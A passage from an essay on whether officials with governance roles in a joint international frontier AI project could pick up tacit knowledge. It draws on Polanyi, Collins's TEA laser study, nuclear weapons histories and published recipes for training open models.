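# Tacit knowledge transfer through governance participation in frontier AI development

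## What tacit knowledge is and how a governance role could pass it on

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement, such as a surgeon's or a good baker's, that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. It has become relevant to AI governance because several writers have proposed that a group of states jointly own or oversee a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Suppose a member state has a board seat and its officials may visit the sites and listen to the engineers, but the project does not share its code, trained models or internal papers. Would the state still learn how to build the models?

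How much partners can learn from a governance role matters to both them and the host government. A host that fears leaks may deny its partners any real oversight, which is needless if they would learn very little from visits and meetings. A partner government may pay for its seat partly in the hope of learning how to develop frontier AI, but it may not learn what it hoped to.

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through a training run rather than writing them by hand. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights little by little until the model does well on its training material. Compute is the processing power a run uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT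 for AI* (Belfield 2024) puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. But having a model's weights is not the same as knowing how to make the next model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, made this distinction in early 2025, when an interviewer for ChinaTalk asked how much tacit knowledge a thief would need to make the most of stolen weights. He answered that running the model is not that difficult, but that using it to develop a successor is substantially harder because its makers have tuned it to their own cluster and setup.

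### Two designs for a joint project

The more detailed of the two designs is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite-communications organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries on which the chip supply chain depends: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI.

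Countries would vote according to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages, and companies could buy shares but not vote. With its majority, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. The other eight founders would average just under 2% each, so a typical ally would have almost no voting weight but would still be represented there.

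Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. *An international project to develop AGI*, the version in Forethought's newsletter, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, in which a large enough group of the parts rebuilds the secret and a smaller group reveals nothing. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures guard against theft by outsiders and an American seizure of the project, but they don't limit what a governor learns by listening. Members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, so a member could not openly use what it had learned for a frontier run of its own, but the know-how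 would matter if that member left the project, broke its promise or shared what it knew.

Belfield envisages a looser partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies in that programme are grouped into tiers that partly reflect how much they pay and how much technology they receive. He doubts that allies in an AI partnership would get formal votes. He thinks the US government would more likely notify and consult them before making its own decision, though they could object and ultimately leave. The computing clusters would all be in the United States, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

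Belfield pays more attention to know-how than Forethought does. He lists "technical insights" into building the systems, alongside the systems themselves, among the things Washington would not want adversaries to steal. He names Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, as the precedent behind this worry. Fuchs is a doubtful comparison for a visiting official, though, because he was a physicist who worked on the project's calculations himself. Belfield's passing remark about the benefits of partnership is more relevant. He says a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will happen, how long it will last, and how much compute and which datasets it will use, so even consultation alone would give members some technical information.

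### What Polanyi and Collins meant by "tacit"

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without focusing on them. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke.

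Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by trying until they discover for themselves what the teacher could not say. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, for example, but the list is useless to medical students who have not learned to apply it at the bedside. People likewise learn to identify species only by practice under a teacher's guidance.

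Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in words, numbers, diagrams or code, so that it can be passed on without them. Polanyi thought that no statement was fully explicit, since a reader needs some tacit understanding to make sense of it. Scholars have long disputed whether an organisation could, with enough effort, turn its tacit knowledge into documents. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) traces this dispute through the management literature, where Nonaka and Takeuchi held that tacit and explicit knowledge convert into each other, and Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content that awaits conversion.

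Part of the trouble is that one word covers several things. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or it does not occur to the person who knows a thing that the other person needs to hear it. A host lends a friend his flat and forgets to mention that the front door opens only if one lifts the handle.
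- Somatic tacit knowledge is a matter of the body, and balance on a bicycle is the standard case. Science could in principle spell it out, though reading the result would not keep anybody upright.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding that bicycle through city traffic takes a sense of what the local drivers expect and will put up with. Collins sees no way of making this explicit, as far as anyone can now foresee.

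Most abilities mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and the kinds look alike from outside because the learner always has to spend time with somebody who knows. That is probably why writers failed to distinguish them for so long, including Collins, as he admits.

"Tacit" is an odd label for relational knowledge, since its holder could state it in a sentence. It is clearer to call everything a project's members know but have not written down "uncodified knowledge", and to keep "tacit" for the part they could not fully write down.

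### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence that documents are not enough comes from a small study of physicists. Early in 1970, after two years of military secrecy, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon called the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"). It was neither large nor expensive. Parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser was a good case to study because success was easy to recognise. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working one could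 make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. In four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, someone went to work for a time at the source laboratory. A single visit was often not enough, and physicists who came home and failed to build a working laser would telephone or go back. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

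Some of the details suggest that parts of laser building, unlike cycling, can be taught without an apprenticeship. Collins explained, as Physics Today reports, that the circuit diagram did not show that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance too high, so the laser did not fire. People who had been to another laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they built one too. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the shape roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail,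 and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this news could have saved about six months and £2,000.

"Keep that wire short" and "banister rail will do" are pieces of information rather than skills. Any of these physicists could have acted on them after one telephone call, if anybody had thought to make it and been willing to. Collins found that unwilling hosts commonly answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which works because the visitor does not know what to ask. In other cases the hosts did not know what mattered either. One success depended on the inductance of a transformer. Its builders thought the inductance insignificant, and only an experienced visitor from the Canadian laboratory spotted it. Decades later, Collins wrote that much of what the laser builders had needed was relational knowledge.

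The study's sample is small, and Collins says he picked a field unusually suited to his thesis because it was new and experimental and much of the knowledge was visible in the hardware. He also allows that somebody might one day build the laser from publications alone. His findings are still instructive, because people passed on two quite different kinds of knowledge during the successful visits, and the early accounts called both tacit.

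### Skills and compact insights

A skill in Polanyi's sense takes practice, usually beside someone who already has it. A compact insight is a fact that is unwritten or kept secret, and is short enough to pass on in conversation. The banister rail is an example. AI developers have such insights too, if Dario Amodei is right. In March 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the industry holds "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, and the figure is an impression, but someone in his position would know whether such secrets exist. Some insights are even shorter than a few lines of code, such as "this method failed at scale".

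Skills and compact insights should leak in different ways.

If a project's knowledge is mostly skill, more of it leaks the longer outsiders work alongside its engineers. Dennis gives an example from 1930s physics in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Early builders of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator invented at Berkeley, often could not make one work without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, however many papers the Berkeley group published. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate. The case with the highest stakes is the nuclear weapons programmes that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied. On this view, an afternoon's tour passes on hardly anything, even if repeated ten times, and a host concerned about leaks should focus on staff exchanges and departing employees.

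If the valuable knowledge is mostly compact insight, the length of contact matters much less, because a single remark can reveal a whole insight. Longer contact adds to the leak mainly by giving people more chances to say the wrong thing. The person who hears the remark doesn't need to be able to use it, as long as they repeat it accurately to someone who can. A host would then need to restrict subjects rather than hours, for example by deciding which failures staff shouldn't mention and which numbers to leave off slides.

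The go-betweens in the laser study complicate this, because they had "all the particulars" and still could not pass on what was needed to build a working laser. Perhaps they lacked skill, or perhaps they lacked a fact such as the length of the wire, which a person who had never built the laser would not have noticed or thought worth repeating. It is unclear from the report which explanation is right. Either way, a compact insight is easy to pass on only when somebody recognises it as one. For example, a visitor who has not spent months trying to machine an electrode would see a banister rail on a bench without realising that it mattered.

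Which knowledge is tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that in its early days worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and a newcomer now needs only training on the machine. Because laboratories can come to buy what once took skill, a finding about how AI know-how spreads may not hold for long.

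### Three channels

A delegate, meaning a person who represents a state in a joint AI project, could encounter the project's uncodified knowledge in three settings. In each, the delegate takes part in oversight or decisions but does none of the technical work.

On a site visit, the delegate tours a data centre or office with an escort and questions the staff. The delegate might be there to confirm that the declared chips are present or that a kill switch is connected. Belfield describes inspections of this kind for domestic regulators, who would check, among other things, that nobody has tampered with the chips. This setting is the closest to the laser physicists' visits, but the physicists went to copy the machine and usually knew how to build others like it.

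At a technical briefing, the engineers or their managers come to the delegate to explain what a planned run is for, what the tests of a finished model found and what might go wrong, and the delegate asks questions. The risk assessments before training and the evaluations before deployment that Belfield foresees would be natural occasions for these briefings. The hosts choose what to present and, like the laser laboratories, can answer questions truthfully without volunteering anything more.

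In board deliberations, the delegate reads proposals, argues and votes. Under Forethought's design, the board would decide which company to hire and when to deploy a model, and its members would struggle to decide well without hearing why the alternatives were rejected. These reasons are often already compact insights, in words that a non-specialist can understand and take home.

None of the three gives the delegate hands-on work in a training run, so on Polanyi's account none of them should pass on much of the skill of conducting one. A governor who serves for years, votes on one large run after another and sees how each turns out may be a partial exception. He learns by practice, with experts beside him, to judge which runs are worth funding. A state that intends to build its own models needs that judgement as well as engineers.

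## What nuclear weapons programmes show about knowledge that documents do not carry

Judgement of this kind is hard to study because the people who have it can't say exactly what it consists of. Nuclear weapons programmes are one of the better sources of evidence. Several states tried to build much the same thing, some of them had papers from an earlier programme to work from, and most learned whether they had succeeded by detonating a test device. In the best-known study of this history, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that developing a bomb depends on knowledge embodied in people, and that the world could therefore, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb.

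MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, contrary to what most people assume, even though humanity will not forget the physics. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge survives only if people keep practising it and train successors. If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, a later government could start again from the archived records only if the work needed no tacit knowledge. Otherwise, the new designers would have to work much of it out afresh, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time.

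The argument therefore depends on whether the work needs tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi examined this question using the wartime history of Los Alamos (the laboratory that designed the first bombs), interviews with weapons designers, and the histories of later programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

### Los Alamos

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory five lectures on what was already known about the bomb. The basic idea was in place, and some physicists thought that little remained except producing the nuclear material, which factories elsewhere would do. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed in 1942 that about six people could solve the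 theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries.

Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on practical tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple, such as shaping unfamiliar metals and making parts more precisely than any earlier customer had wanted.

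Some of what Los Alamos lacked was explicit knowledge. Its worst crisis, in 1944, came from a property of reactor-made plutonium that nobody had measured until then, and anyone could write the number in a report once it was measured. The laboratory's history is good evidence that clever physicists underestimate engineering, but weaker evidence that engineers can't write down what they learn.

### What the designers said

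The interviews are more direct evidence. Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. They kept to unclassified matters, asking how designers work rather than what particular weapons contain.

By then designers relied heavily on computer simulations, which they called codes. A modern code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, but the designers said it did not contain everything they needed to know. Although the underlying physics was well established, a code could only approximate it, so someone had to know which approximations to make and when to distrust the output. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within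 25 per cent of it.

The designers said they made up the difference with "judgment", a feel for what would work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much a small change in materials or manufacture would matter. They said it came from years of going back and forth between theory, simulation, production and test results. One designer tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

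Few people had this judgement. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and said that the number had never exceeded eighty, a peak it reached around 1976. Another thought there were about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. A recruit with a background in relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. (Dennis gives fifty as the figure for the height of the Cold War, which seems to be the late-1980s estimate moved to an earlier date.)

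The fifty did not each have all of the knowledge, so a visitor who got to know one excellent designer would still have missed most of it. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests, and colleagues reviewed every design at length before it went into production. The factories also depended on judgement, because specifications were never exact enough to guarantee identical products. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore ruled on 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to use parts that had been nicked or scratched.

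The designers had a motive to stress tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the best argument against a ban was that computers and paperwork could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspected this motive, but pointed out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to promote their own programs. This is a fair answer, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with thin margins for error. A larger and cruder device tolerates more error, so designers building a state's first bomb may need less judgement than American designers improving on the latest one.

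### Programmes that began with someone else's papers

If documents were enough, a state that had them and the necessary nuclear material should have been able to build a bomb quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore compared how long each programme took and what it inherited. The table gives their approximate dates.

| Programme | Start | First success | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
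| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description, but no contact with its designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | Los Alamos's written knowledge and a few experienced people |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Fragments of Soviet data |

None of the foreign programmes in the table beat the original, even though all of them knew that a bomb was possible.

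The Soviet case is the most instructive because the documents were so good. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, who had helped to design parts of the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team designing its own bomb. He later told The Independent that they decided to build the American one first because they knew it would work. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

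Khariton said that Soviet scientists and engineers had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, even though they had Fuchs's material. The material helped mainly by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Engineering was harder than physics because the scientists had little idea how to manufacture anything in quantity. In 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering.

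Khariton had reason to play down the value of stolen papers. In the early 1990s some veterans of Soviet intelligence were claiming much of the credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov set out to refute them in *The Khariton version*. His case is stronger because Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official in the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, agreed with him. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes Trubnikov as acknowledging that Soviet scientists had used foreign information but insisting that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

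Livermore did not face the usual obstacles to a new weapons programme. It opened in September 1952 in the same country as Los Alamos, staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, and it could draw on the national stock of nuclear material. But only a small minority of the staff had designed a weapon before. The core of the laboratory was a group of about forty from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. A third test, a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no success until March 1955.

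Livermore failed while trying something new, which complicates the lesson Dennis roughly draws, that reading about weapons design is no substitute for doing it. Its leaders deliberately chose new materials and methods instead of copying Los Alamos, in the hope of making something smaller, and people who attempt novel things fail more often whatever their experience. The foreign programmes in the table had less access to American knowledge, yet all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. I would not blame Livermore's failures on ambition or inexperience alone, because an experienced team might have seen sooner that the new approach would disappoint.

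Pakistan would be the clearest test if the facts were firmer. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a warhead that China had already tested successfully. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources, the Pakistanis still needed several years to master a crucial part of it. Dennis adds press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, a shortage of nuclear material can't explain why progress remained slow. But these accounts of a secret programme come from officials and journalists, and the Pakistanis' own version may be quite different.

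### How far the argument goes

Even with this evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed less than their title suggests. They gave three reasons why a state could recover the bomb more easily than Los Alamos invented it. The state would know that the task was possible, which Los Alamos did not. It could find some of the skills in civil nuclear power and conventional explosives, and it might settle for a much cruder weapon than any known programme had aimed for. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper version of the argument, conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and said that South Africa had to some extent done so.

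They defended a view of tacit knowledge as friction, in which rebuilding an arsenal after a long enough pause would take so much time and effort that other states might notice and respond. Later work has kept the idea but given it a smaller role. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one element in unmaking a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

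### The Nth Country Experiment

Thirty years before MacKenzie and Spinardi's article, Livermore ran something close to a direct test. In the early 1960s American officials worried about which states would get the bomb next, which they called the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using secret information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory. All three had recent doctorates and none had worked on weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the project.

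The rules allowed them to read anything in the open literature and to use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations, but barred them from classified material. Their design had to have a "militarily significant" effect, enough to change a small country's standing with its neighbours. The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years part-time, or about three person-years of effort.

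Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966 and presented the design for a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory then sent them around government agencies to brief officials before telling them whether the design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran designer who helped run the experiment, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. Dobson and Selden had even chosen the harder of the two main approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem.

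Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that lack of access to plutonium and uranium, rather than lack of know-how, holds other countries back. This conclusion seriously challenges the view that only an apprentice can learn weapons design.

That conclusion goes too far. Nobody built the device, and most of the practical trouble at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union came from making things, which the three physicists never had to do. The three were also unusual. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

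They also had help that a real Nth country would lack. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run an experiment, they wrote a description and passed it through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The three never met these designers, but they got reliable answers without having to build the apparatus or learn how to make it work. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that experience of testing had formed their judgement. Dobson and Selden also needed an experienced designer to tell them that they had succeeded.

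The experiment is best taken as showing that a few very good people can produce a credible design from public documents. It leaves open how much longer they would have needed to build the weapon. Frank did not think he had shown that knowledge is easy to transfer. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

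### Was it the material all along?

The dates in the table may all be correct without tacit knowledge explaining any of them. Each of the foreign programmes had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon. Even the Nth Country report identified this as the main expense. The Soviet Union's four years look quite fast given that it had to create an entire atomic industry in a country wrecked by war. Before the summer of 1945, according to The New York Review of Books, its scientists had very little uranium, few working accelerators and no great political urgency behind them.

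MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves and did not claim to have answered it. They said that nobody can know how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. They also declined to conclude that designing a bomb takes any particular number of years, since the time also depends on urgency, money and equipment. The duration of these programmes is therefore poor evidence for or against the importance of tacit knowledge. Participants' accounts of where the effort went are better evidence, and they suggest that the designs themselves caused a good deal of trouble.

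Most of the obstacles in these histories were practical, but overcoming a practical obstacle doesn't necessarily take tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of written information about centrifuges but whose machines kept destroying themselves. They eventually traced the fault to a simple precaution that the technicians had not been taking during assembly. Carrigan presents this as an example of tacit knowledge, but the remedy can be stated in a sentence, as can the need for a short wire in the TEA laser.

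MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that Los Alamos might have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, although they thought the record suggested otherwise. So the nuclear histories support a fairly confident claim that documents leave out much of what a project needs. They provide much less evidence about how much of the missing part is skill and how much is compact insight that nobody thought to write down, which is the more important question for a host wondering what a visitor might carry home.

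### Trading one kind of knowledge for the other

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has suggested that laboratories substitute tacit and explicit knowledge for each other over time. If he is right, the amount of tacit knowledge in a laboratory depends on more than how many of its holders have retired. A laboratory that is losing experienced people can spend more on simulation, experiments and record-keeping, while one that has plenty of them can leave things unwritten because asking a colleague is easier.

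American experience since the end of explosive testing fits this reasonably well. The weapons laboratories acquired some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate the tests they could no longer carry out, and used them to train another generation. However, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers at both laboratories believe the reliability of the stockpile still ultimately depends on expert judgement.

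In an earlier pause, the United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Designers who remembered that period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the codes more and more, especially as senior staff left. The codes had not improved as much as that trust had grown. When testing resumed, one test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on weapons in storage.

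Sometimes the exchange goes so far that a skill becomes a product. The polymerase chain reaction is one example. Dennis adds the cyclotron, whose modern successors companies can buy as standard equipment for making computer chips. Products have also replaced much of the work that early weapons programmes did by hand, above all their calculations.

Iraq's programme suggests that buying the equipment is not always enough. From the mid-1970s it spent lavishly, collected the open literature thoroughly and bought much specialised machinery from Western companies. International inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War and found that it had neither enough nuclear material nor a finished design. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a judgement that its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor it may have been relying on for plutonium,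 so Iraq doesn't settle the matter either. Dennis draws a different lesson, that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the Iraqis because they assumed a newcomer would start where earlier programmes had finished, when the Iraqis were repeating some of the Manhattan Project's early steps.

Dennis, writing for an American intelligence journal, concludes that a programme that lacks tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack probably won't stop it. He calls this a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A state with enough money, time and determination, and a civil nuclear industry, will eventually work out for itself what it could not read or be taught. The delay gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure.

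This seems about right. It fits both the Soviet success and the four years it took, without requiring anyone to decide exactly how much of the delay came from tacit knowledge. The history of the hydrogen bomb also supports it. Of the four states that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. By then they had experienced teams and knew it could be done.

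### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases, a country got documents without the people who had written them, as the Soviet Union did and Pakistan reportedly did. A delegate with a governance role in an AI project is in the opposite position, meeting the people but not getting the documents. These cases show that documents are not enough without people, but it doesn't follow that people are enough without documents, and the nuclear histories contain few good tests of that.

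The closest precedent is discouraging for a state that hopes to learn from a seat on the board. Soviet experts spent several years in China in the 1950s, and some of them helped a great deal with reactors and training, but the weapons designers did not. Their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". MacKenzie and Spinardi report that when Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, the two designers left behind some shredded papers on which the Chinese could still read useful data. Those papers are the most valuable thing China is known to have got from the two men.

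People did learn a lot when they went to work in foreign laboratories. Carrigan found that states that built the bomb, or came close, sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home, and almost never recruited foreign scientists for important tasks. The trainees spent months or years handling equipment alongside people who knew it. A delegate who attends quarterly meetings and an occasional tour is much more like the Chinese who shared an office with the monks than like these trainees.

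The nuclear record gives a host more reason to worry about compact insights. Much of what helped later programmes was simply news of what had worked. Britain's 1952 test persuaded French officials that a country like theirs could build a bomb. The Soviet Union could concentrate on plutonium at first, without an equally urgent effort on uranium, because it knew that the plutonium bomb had worked.

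Such news can also help people who don't know where it came from. During the war Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could read the intelligence reports but could not tell his colleagues that they existed. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), describing research by the historian David Holloway, says that Kurchatov proposed promising lines of work and dropped ideas into meetings and seminars, and that the physicists then did their own research. A delegate could do the same for an AI laboratory at home. Knowing that a host project had tried two methods and kept one might be enough to redirect a team that could do the remaining work itself. The delegate might need technical expertise, though, because Kurchatov was a physicist and knew which ideas were worth passing on.

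In Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, the three physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise would give something away. The managers never measured how much such reactions reveal, so their precaution shows only what experienced people feared. The fear makes sense when people show their own ideas to experts who already know the answer, as the physicists would have done in person. A diplomat who listens to a briefing gives the engineers little to react to, but a delegate who describes a training method that his own country is considering, and asks whether it sounds sensible, might learn a good deal from the engineers' reaction even if they say nothing.

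The comparison with documents is also imperfect, because a state that is refused the project's papers can still read published research and download open-weight models, much as Dobson and Selden could read twenty years of open literature on nuclear physics and explosives. What its delegate hears would add to this public knowledge. The Nth Country physicists needed somebody to tell them which of their ideas would work, and a delegate might occasionally bring home that kind of answer.

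The nuclear comparison is most likely to mislead about speed. The Soviet Union lost little by being slow, because a copy of a 1945 bomb was still worth having in 1949. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are also about four years apart, but GPT-4 used ten thousand times as much training compute. A similar delay in AI could therefore leave a state with an obsolete model. Missing know-how may well matter more in AI for that reason, even if it never does more than slow a programme down. But the know-how that a delegate brings home also goes out of date, and a state that needs several years to use it will probably find that the host has adopted newer methods.

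## What running a large training job takes beyond the written recipe

How much useful knowledge a delegate could bring home depends on how much is already public, and AI developers have published far more of their methods than weapons laboratories did. Anyone can read complete recipes for mid-sized models, including the data, the code and many of the mistakes. A state without access to a project's documents would mainly lack what these recipes leave out.

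*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 public innovations in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of a run, in which a model learns to predict text. All were used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or in their predecessors. Nine are ways of spreading a run over many chips, and eight concern model design. Others make each step of the computation more efficient or clean up the data. Barnett classes 29 as coming from industry and seven as academic.

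Barnett asked whether limits on compute would prevent such discoveries, and estimated that a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight Nvidia H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. The catalogue also shows how much of what goes into a strong model is public, but not how much is missing, because Barnett counted only published successes. He left out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a larger model, and whatever closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept private.

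Some open projects have published part of this missing material. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes at length how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, trained its own model SmolLM3. The Marin team posts its experiments and problems as it goes along. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its data, code and saved copies of the model from every stage of development. These accounts are valuable because ordinary papers give a tidied version of the work. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

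The open runs are much smaller than frontier ones. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Frontier engineers presumably meet problems that none of these projects has met.

### Choosing the data

A developer first has to decide which texts the model will learn from, and in what proportions. Hugging Face has published the mixture for SmolLM3, which in the main stage was about 75% English web text, 12% web text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Several of the reasons for such a mixture can each be stated in a sentence. For example, scientific papers can make a small model worse because their style is narrow, and small collections of very good mathematics and code help most near the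 end of a run.

Someone who trusts a sentence like this can still go wrong. One published study recommended that code make up 25% of the data, because it seemed to improve reasoning in general. When Hugging Face tried this, the model did significantly worse on English tests, and the company settled on 10%. It also found no universal rule for when to change the mixture during a run. Its staff watched the test scores, and if mathematics stalled while other subjects kept improving, they took that as a sign to add better mathematics data.

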